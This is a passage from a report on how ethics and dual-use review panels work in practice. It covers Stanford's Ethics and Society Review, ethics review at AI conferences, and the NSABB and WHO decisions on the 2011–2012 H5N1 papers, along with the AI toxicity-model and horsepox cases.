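A long list of possible harms can also create work. If a model lists 50 ways to misuse a paper on smart locks, the list may include misuse by a violent former partner, but somebody still has to recognise that this matters more than the other 49. Neither study compared the suggested harms with what later happened, so their results don't show how many were false alarms.

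## What the records of working panels show

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which has examined proposals for AI research grants since 2020, is the closest thing to a field test of a cross-domain panel. Its organisers have published the issues the panel raised and how researchers responded. AI conferences also publish some counts of their ethics reviews, while biology journals and funders publish much less.

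### How the Stanford panel works

Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal, describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to other parts of the world, and explaining what they will do about them. Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, added the requirement to explain what they will do because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The funding programme judges scientific merit first and sends the panel only the proposals it wants to support.

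At least two panellists read each proposal, one from the project's broad field, such as medicine or engineering, and one from a complementary discipline. The panel has included computer scientists, philosophers, historians, sociologists, anthropologists and medical researchers. Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5, a score the researchers never see. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that caused the most concern and decides which teams must reply. The chairs handle the later exchanges, so panellists don't have to confront colleagues by name.

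The whole process takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* web page. The funding programme holds back the money until the review is complete. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the programme makes the final decision.

The panel reads every proposal the programme wants to fund, so it doesn't rely on researchers to notice hazards in their own work and refer it. Researchers can still avoid the review by finding money elsewhere.

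### The first year

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams to respond, three of the seed teams more than once. It refused none of the proposals in the end, although at least one panellist was interested in vetoing several.

On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised at least one issue that the researchers had left out of their statement. The most common, raised on 11 proposals, was harm to particular groups, such as people too poor to use a new tool. Researchers mentioned dual use in ten statements, and panellists raised it as a new issue on eight proposals. On six proposals, panellists raised issues other than downstream effects, such as consent and data security, which an institutional review board should handle.

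One of the large grants was for AI tutoring systems, which six researchers from computer science, education and psychology planned to test online and in schools. The panel asked them three questions:

- Would schools use the system to replace teachers? The researchers had written that they wanted to help teachers do more, and the panel asked what in the design would ensure this.
- Which students would the training data represent?
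- If the system learned to keep students engaged for as long as possible, would it concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out?

The researchers promised to design the system for a classroom with a teacher present. They said a team member who specialised in teaching marginalised students would lead the work on representation, and that the team would test whether the system worked for different groups. They said the third question was already one of their research goals and promised to consult experts on educational equity. The panel accepted these answers.

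The third question combines knowledge of how a learning algorithm finds shortcuts with knowledge of which students leave school, so it is the kind of question people hope a mixed panel will ask. But the research team was also mixed, and Bernstein and colleagues don't say who on the panel thought of the question.

The panel was less demanding with a seed project on interpreting satellite and aerial images. The researchers had warned that authoritarian governments could use their models for mass surveillance, but thought the added risk was small because such governments could already collect the data they needed. Panellists replied that this was an assumption and that naming a danger does nothing to prevent it. They discussed the risk at length and suggested some precautions, but did not require the researchers to answer or change the project.

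### Whether the panel changed the research

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, journal version) reports a survey answered by researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects. Of those who responded, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37–77%), and all were willing to go through it again. If the review influenced none of the projects whose researchers didn't answer, the share across all 35 would be under 40%.

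Interviews with 16 researchers produced a lower figure, with only four able to name a concrete change. One engineering team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy, and another researcher had changed how their project dealt with privacy and dual use. Six others expected the review to shape their work but were at too early a stage to name a change. Five saw no effect on their design, and one said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

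The interviews also suggest that the figure of 26 proposals may overstate how often the panel raised issues the researchers hadn't considered. An issue counted as new if it was missing from the written statement, which was often only about a page long, so the researchers might have thought of it and left it out. One engineer complained that the panel kept asking about problems, most of which the team had already considered. Half of the interviewees said the process had raised issues that were new to them.

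Some of the benefit probably came from writing the statement, before any panellist read it. One engineer said the team spent two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" so that the panel would not embarrass them. A psychologist learned about the risks of the AI work from a colleague on the same grant, because the statement gave them a reason to discuss it. A university could get these benefits by requiring a statement and having one person read it.

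Panellists also made mistakes. They asked a team studying sea level how it would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The team explained that researchers in its field did not do this, because living near an ice sheet did not make a community's sea level change more. The panel accepted the explanation, and the researcher was pleased to deal with people who would listen rather than with a form. One exchange of messages resolved the mistake, but a panel that could reject a finished paper without hearing from its authors might have done more damage.

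### How much to credit to the mix of disciplines

Stanford did not run a second panel made up only of computer scientists, so nobody knows how many of the same issues such a panel would have found. Bernstein and colleagues don't report whether the insider or the outsider in each pair raised the new issues. Stanford could find this out with fairly little work, because the panellists write separate comments and their departments are known.

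A little evidence suggests that a second reader helps. On nine proposals one panellist had nothing to add, but there was no proposal on which both had nothing to add. A second reader from the same field might have helped just as much. Bernstein and colleagues thought different panellists would probably be similarly concerned about a proposal, but called for a study of whether they would name the same problems.

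The evaluation also had no baseline for how much the researchers had thought about ethics before the review, because they took the survey afterwards. A few had applied to the funding programme partly because it included the review. People outside the panel and the programme conducted the interviews, which may have encouraged candour, but the researchers were still assessing a process that controlled their grants.

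Nobody has reported whether the tutoring team kept its promises or whether any of the 41 projects later caused harm. The panel also met at the funding stage, before there was anything to release. Still, it influenced the future papers of one team, which was building a sensor for stress at work. The team promised to explain in every paper how the design protected privacy and why this mattered, hoping that anyone who copied the sensor would copy the protections too.

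A much larger set of European records supports the idea that reviewers find issues applicants leave out. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* covers 4,936 proposals that reviewers had conditionally cleared for funding. Applicants had identified about 8,000 ethics issues in them, and the experts about 18,300. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering, where experts found more than three times as many issues as applicants.

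These figures overstate how much applicants miss in general, because the study excluded 3,546 proposals that had no ethics issues or had already dealt with them properly. Most of the issues concerned the conduct of the research, such as safety, personal data and work outside the European Union. The experts were research ethics specialists using a checklist, so they may have found more because they were trained and independent, whatever their original disciplines.

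### Five years of proposals

By November 2024 the Stanford panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for grants worth more than $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, gave these totals in a submission to the US National Science Foundation. Bias was the most common risk, raised by researchers or panellists on 80% of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse on 61%. They raised errors by an AI tool on 34%.

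These percentages combine the researchers' statements with the panellists' comments, so they show what people discussed but not what the panel added. The submission doesn't update the first-year figures on how many projects changed.

It does describe one case close to a release decision. A team planned an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. Using examples in the panel's template, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They proposed to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was too weak for a tool that would attract malicious users, and encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, people in industry and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned for help to the panel, which began writing its own guidance on the misuse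 of AI in biomedicine.

In this case the researchers used a template to spot the hazard themselves. The panel rejected an inadequate remedy, which may be just as valuable as spotting the hazard. The submission doesn't show what the team eventually released.

### Which papers reach ethics reviewers at AI conferences

NeurIPS started reviewing ethics in 2020 and asked authors for broader impact statements that year. It gave little guidance on the statements and replaced them with a checklist in 2021, according to *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023). Some of the checklist's questions are about how researchers treated participants and paid crowd workers, not how others might use the research.

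Unlike the Stanford panel, NeurIPS's ethics reviewers see only a small share of the work. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of that year's 9,122 submissions. The conference had recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning, and tried to assign each flagged paper to two with suitable expertise.

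The share of problem papers that reached them can be roughly estimated. In the consistency experiment that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran that year, each committee flagged only about one in seven of the papers the other had flagged. If 35% of the flags were false alarms, and the three papers that both committees flagged had real problems, then each committee referred about 21% of the papers with real problems. Both estimates depend on just three papers, and the true rate could be lower, since two committees are most likely to agree on the obvious cases.

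At a referral rate of 21%, even a perfect panel would miss about four in five of the papers it should see. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found more papers with problems, including some on generating faces or voices and some that used datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons. Such a search takes little effort, but it finds only dangers that somebody has already thought to list.

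The ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often than the committees did about what to flag. Among papers that received two ethics reviews, both reviewers ticked "no issue" on about 35%, neither did on 39%, and they split on 26%. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, compared with about half if they had given the same mix of answers at random.

The reviewers' expertise didn't match the papers very well. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 knew about fairness and discrimination, but only 13 knew about legal compliance. Reviewers flagged 34 papers for fairness and 28 for legal questions, so there were nearly three fairness experts for every fairness paper but fewer than one legal expert for every two legal papers.

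The number of flagged papers then rose:

| NeurIPS | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022, main and dataset tracks | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| 2023, main and dataset tracks | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |

In the track for datasets and benchmarks, the share of submissions flagged fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. The number flagged hardly changed, from 112 to 107, while submissions more than doubled. The ethics chairs saw the falling share as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously (NeurIPS (2023)), but reviewers may also have become less likely to flag a paper.

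Many flags were false alarms. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track and 50 of the 81 in the dataset track. Their counts differ slightly from the later ones in the table. In the main track, reviewers flagged papers without explaining why more than 112 times, which left the ethics reviewers to guess at the problem.

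More recent figures are harder to find. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track but gives no count of ethics flags. At the 2023 rate for that track, reviewers would have flagged about 690 papers. Ethics review continued in 2026. According to *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026), the conference doesn't publicly identify flagged papers, and authors whose papers are accepted can decide whether to publish their ethics reviews. This protects authors from embarrassment over a false alarm, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the flags.

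### What happens after a flag

Ethics reviewers rarely stop a paper. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted eight main-track papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and eventually published all eight. It rejected one because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. These nine were about 3% of the flagged papers. Other authors improved their papers voluntarily, though they replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews.

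ACL, a conference on language technology, had similar results in 2024. Reviewers flagged 391 papers, but the ethics chairs decided that only 75 needed a full review. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists 24 papers with minor issues, 27 with major ones and four that the ethics committee wanted to reject. Authors submit to a shared pool, then choose whether to enter their paper for the conference. Of the papers with minor issues, 19 went on to ACL, which accepted 12. Only seven of those with major issues went on, and ACL accepted three.

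Serious criticism may have discouraged some authors from continuing, but their papers may also have been weaker in other ways. The ethics chairs asked future organisers to tell them which papers the conference accepted. Without that information, a committee can't learn whether anyone followed its advice.

The best evidence on whether authors heed ethics reviewers comes from ICLR, another large AI conference, which makes all its submissions and reviews public. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged, rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. ICLR had rejected 1,857 of these or the authors had withdrawn them. Nishi and colleagues searched for later versions and compared 446 of them with the originals:

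| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the ethical concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Changes to procedures could include getting consent from participants or restricting access to data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the paper had been rejected.

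These numbers somewhat understate how effective ethics review is. If a flag was a false alarm, the authors were right to change nothing. If 35% of the flags were false alarms, as at NeurIPS in 2021, then about 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem, and the 76 that changed would be 26% of them. The study also couldn't count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. But some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the flag.

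Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to be interviewed, but only three agreed. One had removed part of a paper and recruited 5,000 people to relabel data, but still thought the main criticism was about presentation. This author blamed computer science reviewers for focusing on one aspect and missing the larger picture. Nishi and colleagues recommend matching reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, because authors dismiss critics who seem to misunderstand the work. Authors may therefore easily ignore outside members even when they are right about a hazard.

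Nishi and colleagues also want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer could then check the old concern without the new reviewers learning where the paper had been rejected. The Stanford panel doesn't lose its influence this way, because researchers can't get the grant until they have satisfied it. Stanford's 58% and ICLR's 17% aren't directly comparable, because the first is what researchers said about their own plans and the second is what other people found in finished papers.

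### Journals and federal reviewers

The American Society for Microbiology uses both software and people to screen manuscripts at its 16 journals. The software looks for worrying phrases and for agents on the government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, while people answer a set of questions about each manuscript. *Biorisk Management Case Study* reports that the journals then rely on extensive in-house expertise to judge the difficult ones. Using both kinds of screening makes referral less dependent on one alert reviewer. But if most of the in-house experts are microbiologists, they may miss the same things as the authors.

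*One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of life-science journals in which only nine of the 155 that replied (5.8%) had reviewed a dual-use study in the previous five years. Few journals had a written policy, so some of the others may have published such a study without recognising it.

Review has occasionally changed what a journal published. A 2016 statement to the National Academies describes two papers on a new type of botulinum toxin that resisted the available treatments. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published both after the authors agreed to leave out the genetic sequence. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, refusals are rarer, even in the best-known disputes over dangerous virus research.

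The public record on funders' reviews is even thinner. Three large British funders began checking grant applications for potential misuse in 2005, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* found little public explanation of how these checks worked in practice. In 2017, the US government set up a special review of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and agencies sent it only a few projects.

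It is hard to learn much from so few cases. A panel that handled five projects with no known mistakes could still have a true error rate as high as 45%. At that rate, it would get five in a row right about 5% of the time. Panels could learn more by pooling their experience, but the National Academies found in 2017 that people were not adequately assessing or sharing lessons from efforts to manage the release of risky research. Journal editors and researchers outside federally funded institutions also had no regular way to ask government experts for advice.

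### What decades of institutional review boards have shown

Institutional review boards should be easier to evaluate than release panels because they review more cases and the people they protect are easier to identify than the possible victims of a published method. If boards work, their decisions should lead to fewer injuries or better consent, which researchers could look for.

Much of the research is still about how ethics review committees operate. Morton (2021), in *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, observed eight meetings at which committees considered 17 applications, and interviewed 12 reviewers. Morton noted that few people had looked closely at how reviewers reach decisions in practice. This kind of work can show whether a committee listens to its lay members, but not whether participants are safer as a result.

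Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that some researchers treat approval as a hurdle to clear before they can start, and that committees should also review studies afterwards. *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies* similarly calls on committees to test how they add value, including from the point of view of researchers and sponsors.

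Release panels could start with a modest retrospective review. Stanford has written promises from many of its research teams, and its organisers planned to ask for annual updates. Someone could check how many of those promises the teams kept, which hazards they discovered later, and whether either panellist had mentioned them. This would show whether researchers still followed the panel's advice after they received their funding, though not how much serious misuse the panel had prevented.

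## The 2011–2012 bird flu papers: two panels, opposite advice

In the winter of 2011–2012, two panels with very different members considered the same two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. NSABB, the US biosecurity board, advised against publishing them in full. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, made up mostly of flu researchers and health officials, preferred full publication. NSABB then reversed its advice. This is the closest thing to a side-by-side test of how a panel's membership affects its decisions, although much else differed too.

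### How the papers reached the board

H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Nobody knew whether it could spread easily between mammals. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, separately made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

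The work had begun with a panel of experts that NIH asked in 2006 to set priorities for bird flu research. The panel called for experiments on how the virus might come to spread between people. Robert Webster, a flu virologist on that panel, told Nature that its members paid close attention to laboratory safety but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), NIH did not know that the results could be misused until the teams submitted their manuscripts.

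A National Academies report had already listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, and Paul Keim, NSABB's acting chair, thought the bird flu work matched at least two of them. Lynn Enquist, a molecular biologist on the board, also thought it clearly belonged on the list, according to Luiggi's *H5N1 Insiders Speak Out*. But no rule required anyone to check. A simple checklist of the seven kinds might have flagged both projects for review years earlier, whatever the reviewers' disciplines.

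Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board had seen either manuscript. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, said the board's discussion came "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

Accounts differ on who referred the papers to NSABB. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who represented the public's perspective on the board, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked NSABB for advice. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024) instead reports that the journals' editors spotted the danger and consulted NSABB. Both accounts could be true if the editors alerted officials first.

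In a January 2012 article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members credited the research teams, the journals and their peer reviewers, and the government with recognising the hazard. The board itself judged how serious the hazard was and proposed what to do about it. The case therefore offers little evidence that mixed panels notice what peer reviewers miss.

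### NSABB's first advice

Eight board members read the manuscripts first, starting in mid-October 2011. The rest of the board then joined them, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, was at first uncomfortable with cutting information from a paper, but he was persuaded by the data and expert analysis that others could repeat the work too easily.

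On 21 November, the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods and other details, which only approved scientists and health officials would receive. The government announced this advice on 20 December. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that members also feared full publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accident more likely.

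Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, thought the board had too little information. In the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (2014), she points out that members spoke to Fouchier and Kawaoka but did not visit their laboratories or interview the teams in depth, so they couldn't tell how much hands-on skill the work required. Intelligence analysts became involved only after the board had given its first advice. Vogel wanted analysts to consult social scientists too, about what terrorists want and how hard it is to repeat an experiment from a paper.

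This objection has some weight because virologists later overestimated what laboratory beginners could do. The microbiologists on the NSABB may have made the same mistake, but nobody tested whether an outsider could follow the manuscripts.

### The meeting in Geneva

WHO invited 22 people to a closed meeting on 16–17 February 2012. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, Keim, Anthony Fauci of NIH, and an editor from each journal.

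The participants read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security and heard the authors present their work. They also learned that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some had not realised. WHO asked them to find practical answers to who should have access to the findings and what should happen to the viruses, and told them not to debate the wider concerns about the research.

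They agreed that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the missing details with everyone who needed them. It would have to deal with many countries' laws and keep the details secret among widely scattered users. Redaction might not have worked anyway, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could have worked out the missing details.

The WHO group preferred full publication, but only after a safety and security review and a plan to explain the research to the public. Keim and Fauci did not support publishing in full, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). Fauci took this position even though his institute had paid for the work.

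Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the group probably leaned against restrictions because it included many scientists and because WHO wanted to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Fouchier himself described the participants as "a group of experts on influenza research" and said a wider discussion was needed, according to AFP's *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012).

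### Who sat on each panel

The table compares the 22 board members who signed the January article with the 22 people on WHO's list, which Avian Flu Diary (2012) reproduced. The counts are approximate because they rely mainly on job titles and employers, which don't always show a person's earlier career.

| | NSABB | WHO meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza researchers | None listed at an influenza laboratory | About 12, including the heads of two national virology departments |
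| Public health and research officials | None listed at a government agency; at least 2 public health specialists | About 6 |
| Security specialists | At least 1, at a biodefence institute | None by job title; Keim represented NSABB |
| Ethicists | None identifiable from their posts | 1, who also specialised in health law |
| Lawyers and judges | At least 2 | None besides the ethicist |
| Journal editors | None listed as editors | 2 |
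| Authors of the papers | None | 2, also counted as influenza researchers |

The table probably understates the range of NSABB's expertise. The board's *Members* web page lists bioethics and intelligence among the fields represented. The board also had outside help on influenza. Webster, from the 2006 panel, contributed substantially to its January article.

NSABB was clearly the more mixed panel, and its first advice was more cautious. This would be expected if specialists tend to see the benefits of work in their own field while outsiders pay more attention to misuse. But the WHO group had expertise that NSABB lacked. It included officials from Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers and where officials saw redaction as withholding information. These members were well placed to explain how secrecy might damage cooperation on flu.

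The panels also overlapped. Keim belonged to both, and Fauci was a non-voting member of NSABB.

### Why NSABB changed its advice

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence, and then questioned the authors. All 18 who voted favoured publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

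A board that had unanimously opposed full publication in November therefore unanimously supported it for one of the papers four months later. Its membership had changed little, so the mix of disciplines can't explain the reversal. That also makes it risky to credit membership for the earlier difference between NSABB and the WHO group. Several other things had changed:

- **The manuscripts.** Both teams had revised their papers to clarify the results, the benefits and the safety measures.
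- **The data.** The board saw unpublished information about the virus in nature, which made the papers seem more useful for surveillance.
- **The security advice.** Members heard a classified briefing on the risks.
- **Federal policy.** On 29 March, the day before the vote, the government released its first policy on dual-use research of concern. The board said this informed its discussion. Members may have found it easier to approve these papers knowing that officials would check similar projects earlier.
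- **The options.** NIH's director, Francis Collins, told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system for sharing redacted details quickly. They effectively had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

The board may have reversed its advice mainly because redaction was no longer an option. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought NIH should never have funded the research, also saw the reversal as practical, telling Butler and Ledford that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. Kawaoka thought the board had come to understand the public health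 benefits better.

The Congressional Research Service found that NSABB had not explained how much weight it gave to each factor. But Keim and several other members still thought controlled access would have been best, so the board's new advice did not mean that they now considered the papers harmless. The WHO group also thought the world might eventually need a controlled-access system. The two panels may therefore have disagreed less about the danger than about whether redaction was possible.

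### The majority and the dissenters

In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. It thought the findings could improve surveillance and vaccine planning, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. It added that the board would have to reconsider publication if Fouchier's final version included information that would let someone make a virus with both properties.

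The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper already came too close to that limit. In their view, his virus could spread between ferrets and seemed as dangerous as the original. They also doubted the benefits. If the virus evolved differently in nature, watching for the changes described in the paper could distract surveillance teams from more important ones. Those teams were also poorly equipped to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

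Much of this dispute was about how harmful and contagious the altered viruses were, which nobody had properly measured. The WHO meeting's report explained that neither study was designed to establish this. Relman told Nature that he had seen no data to convince him that Fouchier's virus was any less dangerous than the original. Keim said even the members who voted to publish were uneasy about the uncertainty. Another experiment might have helped more than adding another kind of expert, though it could have created new risks.

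The known votes don't divide neatly by profession. The dissenters included a microbiologist (Relman), a retired judge (Ehrlich) and a public health researcher (Michael Osterholm). Michael Imperiale, a virologist, favoured publishing both papers. Keim declined to reveal his vote. If NSABB had published all 18 votes, researchers could have checked whether specialists and outsiders voted differently, though 18 votes would be too few to prove much.

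### Osterholm's letter and NIH's reply

On 12 April, Osterholm sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official who directed the board. He argued that NIH had planned the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. He thought officials were more interested in getting the government out of a difficult position than in weighing the risks carefully, though he did not suggest a sinister motive. Patterson replied on 25 April.

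The table draws on two 2012 CIDRAP News articles, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* and *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News.

| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| The agenda and speakers gave a one-sided picture | NIH wanted only a rigorous discussion, and Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda |
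| No disinterested expert assessed how easily someone could repeat the work | The board's members were themselves impartial experts, and most thought the papers would not immediately help an attacker |
| NIH did not invite senior flu experts he wanted the board to hear | NIH had received no suggestions from him |
| Nobody from front-line H5N1 surveillance spoke | A US agriculture official and a senior WHO official represented that work |
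| The security briefing was nearly useless and ignored careless scientists and attacks on farm animals | Several agencies gave the briefing, and many members called it "thorough and helpful" |

Patterson's point about the draft agenda is fair, since Osterholm could have objected before the meeting. Her answer about repeating the work is less convincing. According to Osterholm, the speakers who addressed that question did similar research, so the board's decision could affect their own papers. A board member with general training in microbiology could not fully replace a specialist with no stake in the decision. Osterholm and Patterson contradict each other on whether he suggested other experts, and their published statements don't show who is right.

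Ehrlich thought Osterholm had made "very valid points". If Osterholm was right, the board had varied members but heard from a narrow set of witnesses, which would have wasted some of the advantage of a mixed panel. Osterholm also reported that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that was not in the manuscript. Osterholm expected the board to face the same problem again because of that result.

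Ehrlich later proposed replacing NSABB with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget and decide when to meet. An agency that had funded a project would be allowed only a limited part in discussing it. The commission would also advise journals, and its voting members could include people from the intelligence agencies.

### What happened afterwards

The government accepted the board's new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* later published Fouchier's. *Nature* had commissioned its own risk assessment, which also favoured full publication, and its editors said they would not consider redacting key details from future papers. NIH removed the power to review such papers from NSABB's charter that April, according to the Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today’s Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014).

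The March policy did more to address the late referral. Applying it, NIH found 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins and classified ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of which involved influenza. Epstein (2025) concludes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the policy would have caught the two ferret projects when the researchers first proposed them.

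It is less clear whether publishing the papers improved surveillance. *Dual-use decision making* (2015) reports that supporters credit such studies with raising awareness of the pandemic threat, and that some think the studies help researchers develop treatments. In 2025, a critic writing in Biosafety Now's *Chilled Virology* pointed out that a search found 1,384 publications on H5N1 vaccines from 1997 to 2011, before either paper came out. Vaccine research therefore did not depend on the papers, though they may still have helped it. Relman remained unconvinced, and in CIDRAP News' *Experts air concerns about federal gain-of-function review*, he and a colleague described this kind of H5N1 research as a significant risk for little apparent benefit.

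No misuse of the papers appears to have been discovered. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the risk was negligible. If the chance of misuse had been 5% a year, the chance of seeing none in 14 years would still have been about 49% (0.95¹⁴). For a virus that could cause a pandemic, even a much smaller chance of misuse might have justified withholding the details.

By 2015, the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety, according to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015). If publication encouraged other laboratories to do similar work, it may have increased the risk of an accident, even if no terrorist ever read the papers.

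As with any release decision, nobody can know what the other choice would have led to. Even a future attack with a similar virus would not prove the first advice right, because the attacker might have needed only the general conclusions, which NSABB was always willing to publish.

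## Other release decisions and what reviewers missed

The bird flu papers went before two panels, so their advice can be compared. Most disputed work gets only one review, if any, so the main clue to what its reviewers missed is what other people noticed afterwards. Six decisions made between 2015 and 2025 have enough of a public record to check. The later critics were sometimes wrong too, so an objection doesn't prove the reviewers made a mistake.

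### A question nobody had asked

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, makes drug-discovery software, including models that predict how toxic a molecule will be so that chemists can avoid dangerous ones. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to a conference on science that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, and asked it to explain how someone could misuse such software. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the company's researchers had never considered the question, even though they had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola.

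Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues then tested the idea on a computer. The software generated many molecules it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The team made none of them. In March 2022, the team published a warning to other drug developers that left out details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see those details.

The company had already published some of its toxicity models. Someone should have referred them for misuse review first, but apparently no one did. NIH grants had helped pay for the company's software, but the US dual-use rules of the time covered only experiments with listed pathogens and toxins.

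The 2022 paper involved a much wider range of people. Its four authors included a social scientist who studies biological weapons and a specialist from the Swiss laboratory. The journal thanked two reviewers, an expert in computer-aided drug design and a philosopher who works on AI ethics.

The outsiders mainly contributed a simple question, which a funder could put on a form. Using Stanford's template, another team found a similar hazard in its own toxicity software.

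In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and pointed out that the world already has plenty of chemical agents. Turning a design into a weapon also takes much more work. These points concern the size of the risk, but before the invitation the company had not considered the risk at all. It afterwards promised to restrict access to its future models. In *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, Ekins (2024) presented the warning to a US government seminar.

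### Specialists who saw little new

In January 2018 the journal PLOS ONE published a paper describing how David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and colleagues had built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and only two laboratories in the world officially hold the virus. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate the smallpox virus.

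Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, report that their horsepox work had all the necessary institutional approvals and a legal review, and that four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. But biosafety approval mostly concerns accidents. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the greatest risk came from the information in the paper. Inglesby also cited Evans's own view that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of the steps involved.

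NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, pointed out that US dual-use rules did not apply because a private company had paid for the research, the laboratory was in Canada and horsepox was not a covered agent. Pandora Report's *Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2024) concludes that biosafety and ethics rules would probably have led to a review if the work had been done under the US system. The July 2026 policy covers the re-creation of extinct agents, but it still would not apply to a privately funded project in Canada.

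At least one journal that declined the paper mentioned biosecurity. NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) describes how PLOS ONE's dual-use committee reviewed it. The chair, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus expert who knew Evans well and served on WHO's smallpox committee, as Evans had. McFadden and about half a dozen others discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks. McFadden said the group had "sufficient internal expertise to make a call", so it did not ask security specialists for advice.

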